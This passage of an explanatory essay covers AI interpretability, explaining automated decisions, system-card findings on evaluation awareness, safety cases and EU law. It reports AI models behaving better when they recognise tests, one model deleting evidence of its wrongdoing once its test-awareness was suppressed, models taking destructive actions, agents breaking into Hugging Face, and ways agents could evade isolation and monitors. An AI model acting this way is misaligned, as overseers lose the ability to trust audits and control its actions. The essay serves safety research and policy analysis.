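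The same reasoning does not apply to every draft. The fine-tuned GPT-4o hid security flaws in code that beginners could read without noticing anything wrong. A person has to run tests and security checks on code as well as read it. Trusting software that controls a medical device requires much stronger evidence than a second reading.

### Deciding a benefit claim

A benefits office is a different case because the person harmed by a mistake has not chosen the system and cannot check its work. Suppose the office gives a model an applicant's bank statements and letters, and the model refuses the claim. The applicant needs to know which rule the office applied, which facts it used and why they led to a refusal. This is an explanation of an output in the strict sense, and it has to be faithful to how the model reached the decision. If the refusal letter gives low working hours as the reason, but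 the model refused the claim because it misread a bank transfer as income, the applicant will collect evidence about their hours instead of the transfer.

Asking the model to write the reason doesn't meet this need. In the experiments with planted hints, models often changed their answers because of a hint and then didn't mention the hint. An attribution graph might reveal more, but making one takes more research than any office could do for every claim.

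A simpler option is for the office to put its benefit rules, which are already written down, into ordinary software that anyone with access can inspect. A language model could find the wages and dates in the documents, and the applicant could confirm or correct them before the software applies the rules. The refusal would then follow from stated facts and a stated rule, and the applicant could challenge either. This design fits Rudin's proposal because it replaces an opaque decision with a readable one. The model may still misread the documents, but the applicant can see its mistakes.

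A readable rule can still be a bad one. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that sent people debt notices by assuming that they had earned their yearly income evenly through the year. If someone earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13, the system would average her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights. It would treat her as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and might demand money she didn't owe. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake without knowing how to program. The mechanism was simple, but people lacked an explanation of the rule and the chance to dispute it.

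If the office insisted on letting the model decide, staff could test for some influences on its decisions without understanding its internals. They could change only the name on an application and run it again. If 40 decisions in 2,000 changed, they would know that names affected 2% of these cases, which is causal evidence by Woodward's standard. But they would have to think of each irrelevant factor in advance, and finding no effect from names wouldn't rule out an effect from, say, spelling mistakes. An explanation of the mechanism could help them find influences they hadn't thought to test. Until researchers can explain how the model makes this kind of decision, it isn't reasonable for the office to let it refuse claims on its own, even if it makes fewer mistakes on average than the staff. The office can use the model to find claims it should approve quickly or examine again, and leave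 each refusal to a person who can give the rule and the facts behind it.

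## What do developers and regulators rely on in place of a full explanation?

Developers release new models every few months, although nobody can fully explain how any of them works. Developers rely mainly on testing a model's behaviour, limiting what it can access, and monitoring it. Since 2025, some have also examined a model's internals before releasing it. Developers describe much of this evidence in a system card, a report they publish with a new model.

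### Looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) described what the company believed was the first interpretability assessment of a model before release. Anthropic was worried because the model recognised many of its safety tests as tests and usually behaved better than normal when it did. In about 13% of the conversations staged by an AI auditor, the model refused to go along or remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic then had a second model reject the auditor's least realistic messages, which reduced evaluation awareness by about a quarter and raised the measured rate of misbehaviour by about 5%.

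A model might also recognise a test without writing that it has. To look for this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers and compared an early version of the assistant with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, a feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" had grown more than any other. They measured the feature only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the increase.

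They then collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent a test or a fiction. Ten came from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as having a conversation. They pushed the activations away from one of these directions at every token and watched what the model did in 100 tempting scenarios.

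Without the intervention, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks rarer, and suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. In one scenario, company emails showed that an inspection was about to uncover the assistant's wrongdoing. The unaltered model refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. With the "testing" direction suppressed, it deleted the evidence. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features, and the model never misbehaved.

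By the rule of three, 100 tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 3%. The intervention suggests that the rate may be higher in situations the model takes to be real. This isn't proven, because Anthropic discusses two other possible explanations. The suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning, or the directions may have partly represented its ethical behaviour as well as its recognition of tests. The effect also varied widely, and in one set of scenarios about financial crime, the model did nothing wrong under any of the interventions.

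Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The results from the 100 scenarios leave this uncertain. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and with so few scenarios a gap of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. A test using 50 scenarios about sabotaging research supports the conclusion better. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only a few cases, even when the researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness.

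Anthropic relied more on the model's behaviour than on internal checks when deciding whether to release it. It chose safeguards based on tests of the model's abilities. It was confident in the model's conduct largely because the model behaved similarly in training, in tests and in trial use, and because many of the subtler tests had not aroused the model's suspicion. Anthropic used the internal checks to judge how far the behavioural results might be misleading. Those checks could still have changed the verdict, since a misconduct rate of 60% under suppression would have discredited the clean test results.

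The researchers also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training, though Anthropic cautioned that this doesn't rule deception out.

### From an experiment to a routine score

Anthropic continued this work with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone.

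By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026, it was turning readings from interpretability tools into a score. An investigator uses these tools to examine each transcript of the behavioural audit, and a judge model rates the evidence for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the readings link the awareness to a particular choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5 received such a rating. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model.

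Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls this behavioural audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. Yet by Anthropic's own measure, the model's recognition of a test affected a choice in over a third of the transcripts.

When a model can tell that it is being tested, the effect on an audit's results depends on which scenarios it recognises. In an audit of 1,000 scenarios, a model might recognise 360 as tests and behave well in all of them. If those 360 are a random selection, the true failure rate is about 1.6 times the measured one (1/0.64). But perhaps only 400 of the scenarios tempt the model to misbehave, and those 400 also look the most artificial. If they include all 360 that the model recognises, only 40 scenarios provide a real test, and the true rate could be ten times the measured one.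 The model recognises 36% of the scenarios in both cases, so auditors can't tell from that figure alone how far the measured rate is from the true one.

cheema makes this complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card, which gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 did produce such an estimate, though only for a few sets of scenarios. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another model's card, adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes only that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

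Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low and refers to a risk report from August. Before that report, the company had considered the risk very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic therefore changed its judgment because of what models had done rather than anything researchers had read in their activations.

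Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### What a safety case has to establish

Test results alone don't show whether a model is safe, so some developers want to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea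 to advanced models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

A developer can argue that a system is safe without explaining how it works, just as a zookeeper can argue that visitors are safe from a tiger by pointing to the fence. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished several kinds of safety argument, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. Tests of the model's abilities support the first argument, and tests of the controls support the second. The third is the hardest to support because it concerns what the model will do when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

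Anthropic made an argument of this type in a risk report on Opus 4.6. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also relied on internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits, and judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible. Much of the argument depends on the premise about deception, because an audit reveals little about a model that can fool its auditors. That premise becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

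OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 29 September 2026, it set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. Their main steps rest on different kinds of evidence:

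| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | Behaviour, and a rough account of what training rewards |
| Measure how often models recognise tests, and stop above a set limit | Behaviour, or internal readings if the developer has them |
| Hide the chain of thought from the automated graders | A partial explanation of training |
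| Isolate the model, and keep trying to break the isolation | Containment |
| Store records of what agents do so that nobody can alter them | Containment, and later study of behaviour |
| Monitor live, and pause a run automatically after a serious alert | Behaviour |

The third step shows how a partial explanation can be useful. If graders could see a model's reasoning and penalised it for planning to cheat, the optimiser could raise the reward by making the model either cheat less or write less about cheating. In the second case, developers could no longer rely on the written reasoning to reveal cheating. They can foresee this danger from how reinforcement learning works, without knowing how the model reasons.

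OpenAI also monitors its model's internal activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

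A second stage is needed because there are so many tokens. A classifier that wrongly flagged one token in a million would still raise 1,000 false alarms per billion tokens. Such a classifier can work without an explanation of the mechanism. Like the linear probe that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts, it only has to find a pattern that correlates with trouble, so it may miss trouble that looks different inside the network.

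None of these steps shows that the model itself is safe, so OpenAI combines them. If the isolation fails once in 100 attempts to escape and the monitor misses one escape in 100, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, as long as the failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent skilled enough to get through the isolation may also be better at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses every successful escape, it adds nothing and the rate is still one in 100. A safety case that multiplies these rates therefore needs an argument that the failures are independent, and for a model trying to evade both layers, that is a claim about the model's abilities and goals.

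By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was training its most advanced models without live access to the internet. It depends heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. After release, alignment and controls around the model become more important, because a coding assistant has to reach its user's files and an agent that books travel has to reach the internet. The safety argument based on containment is therefore weakest when the most people use the model, and it has to rely more on how the model will behave. A verified explanation of the model's mechanism would be most valuable then, but developers have to rely mainly on tests.

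### Amodei's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared the long-term goal to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie, seek power or fail in particular ways. He thought such a scan might be five to ten years away and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

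An experiment at Anthropic offers some hope that auditors can find a model's hidden objective without a full explanation of how the model works. Researchers trained a model with such an objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, partly with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth team, which could only query the model from outside, failed. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have found the objective from the model's internals alone.

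Neel Nanda replied the next month in an essay whose title states its conclusion, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued roughly as follows:

1. To rule out deception, researchers would have to show that something is absent from the model.
2. Their tools miss features and leave errors that nobody can interpret, so deception could be in the part they can't read.
3. The tools may work less well on future models, and researchers have few confirmed cases of deception to test them on.

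Nanda did not think tests of behaviour would be reliable either, because a capable model could behave well until it had a reason not to. He concluded that developers should combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability. Two methods that fail for different reasons can be useful together even if neither is good enough alone.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei wrote about detecting most problems and Nanda about ruling out one of the most difficult. A tool could find nine out of ten ordinary faults and still miss a deceptive model. For a safety case, the fault it misses may be the important one, so Amodei's aim could be met without establishing that a model is trustworthy.

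The evidence up to November 2026 fits Nanda's description better. On Sonnet 4.5, internal checks exposed a weakness in the behavioural tests that those tests could not have measured, which is what a second layer is for. Anthropic has since made such readings a regular part of its audits, and the readings have themselves become a subject of dispute. They cover a few chosen properties, such as evaluation awareness, and that is a long way from most problems. (Some researchers hope that readable neurons will make better audit tools.)

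It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had achieved the aim, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. The obvious test is to plant some problems and count how many investigators find. If they found 18 out of 20, the true detection rate could still be about 70%. Planted problems may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, since someone had to think of them first.

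### The explanation that European law requires

European law gives people some rights to explanations, but it requires much less explanation than researchers want. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. They must describe features that help to explain its output only "where applicable".

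Developers and regulators rely mostly on evidence from testing. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, an employer who buys a system for sorting job applications is entitled to know how accurate it is for different groups of people and how to interpret its scores. Article 13 does not require the provider to know which parts of the network produce a score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A benefits office could probably satisfy this by explaining that a model had extracted the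 applicant's income from a bank statement, that an official had applied the income limit, and that the income was too high. If the model alone had refused the claim, the office would still have to explain the main elements of the decision, even though nobody there could trace how the model reached it.

Neither article is of much practical use yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it can probably do little until that classification applies.

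An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, already goes further in one respect. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Case C-203/22 arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit too poor. She asked the firm behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

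The word "actually" excludes an explanation that is merely plausible, such as a language model's untested account of why it refused a request. The court did not require a mechanism, and it held that handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be sufficient because the person couldn't understand it. Publishing a model's parameters would fail this test for the same reason.

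The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. A firm can find this out by changing one entry and running the model again, even if it doesn't understand the model. This works well for a score with a few inputs. If a woman with an income of €1,800 learns that she would have been accepted at €2,000, she knows that her income counted and can check whether the firm has the right figure.

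Changing one fact to see whether the decision changes is much less informative for a language model that reads an applicant's whole file of letters, because the firm has to choose which of thousands of possible changes to try. Testing facts one at a time can also mislead. If either of two late payments would have been enough for a refusal, removing one changes nothing, and the firm might tell the applicant that neither mattered. The law can require a true explanation of such a decision, but a firm that uses an opaque model may be unable to give one.

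The firm can't refuse to answer just by claiming trade secrecy. The court ruled that the firm must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

### Reports and audits

Laws for developers of the largest models mainly require evidence of testing. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can fulfil them. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it promise to assess and test for serious risks, including loss of control over a model, and to report serious incidents. Before releasing a model, they must also explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

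The last requirement comes close to a safety case. It is also useful for systems that nobody fully understands, because it makes a developer commit itself in advance. A developer that relied on its model being unable to recognise tests, for instance, would have to reconsider as soon as the model began to recognise them. But developers can fulfil all these duties with tests, containment and monitoring. Evidence about the model's internals may strengthen their justification, but they can sell the model without fully explaining how it works.

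California's law on frontier AI also relies on disclosure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit both that law and the European code. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, some that it uses only internally. Including internal models makes sense because an unreleased model can do damage, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

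A developer that reports on itself can leave out inconvenient information. Independent audits, the subject of Illinois' SB 315, are one remedy. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it describes, kept to its own limits and reported failures as well as successes. These checks cover the company's conduct, so they don't require understanding how the model works. To judge whether the model would behave as well outside the tests, an auditor would need access to its internals, and would face the same gaps in understanding as the company's own researchers.
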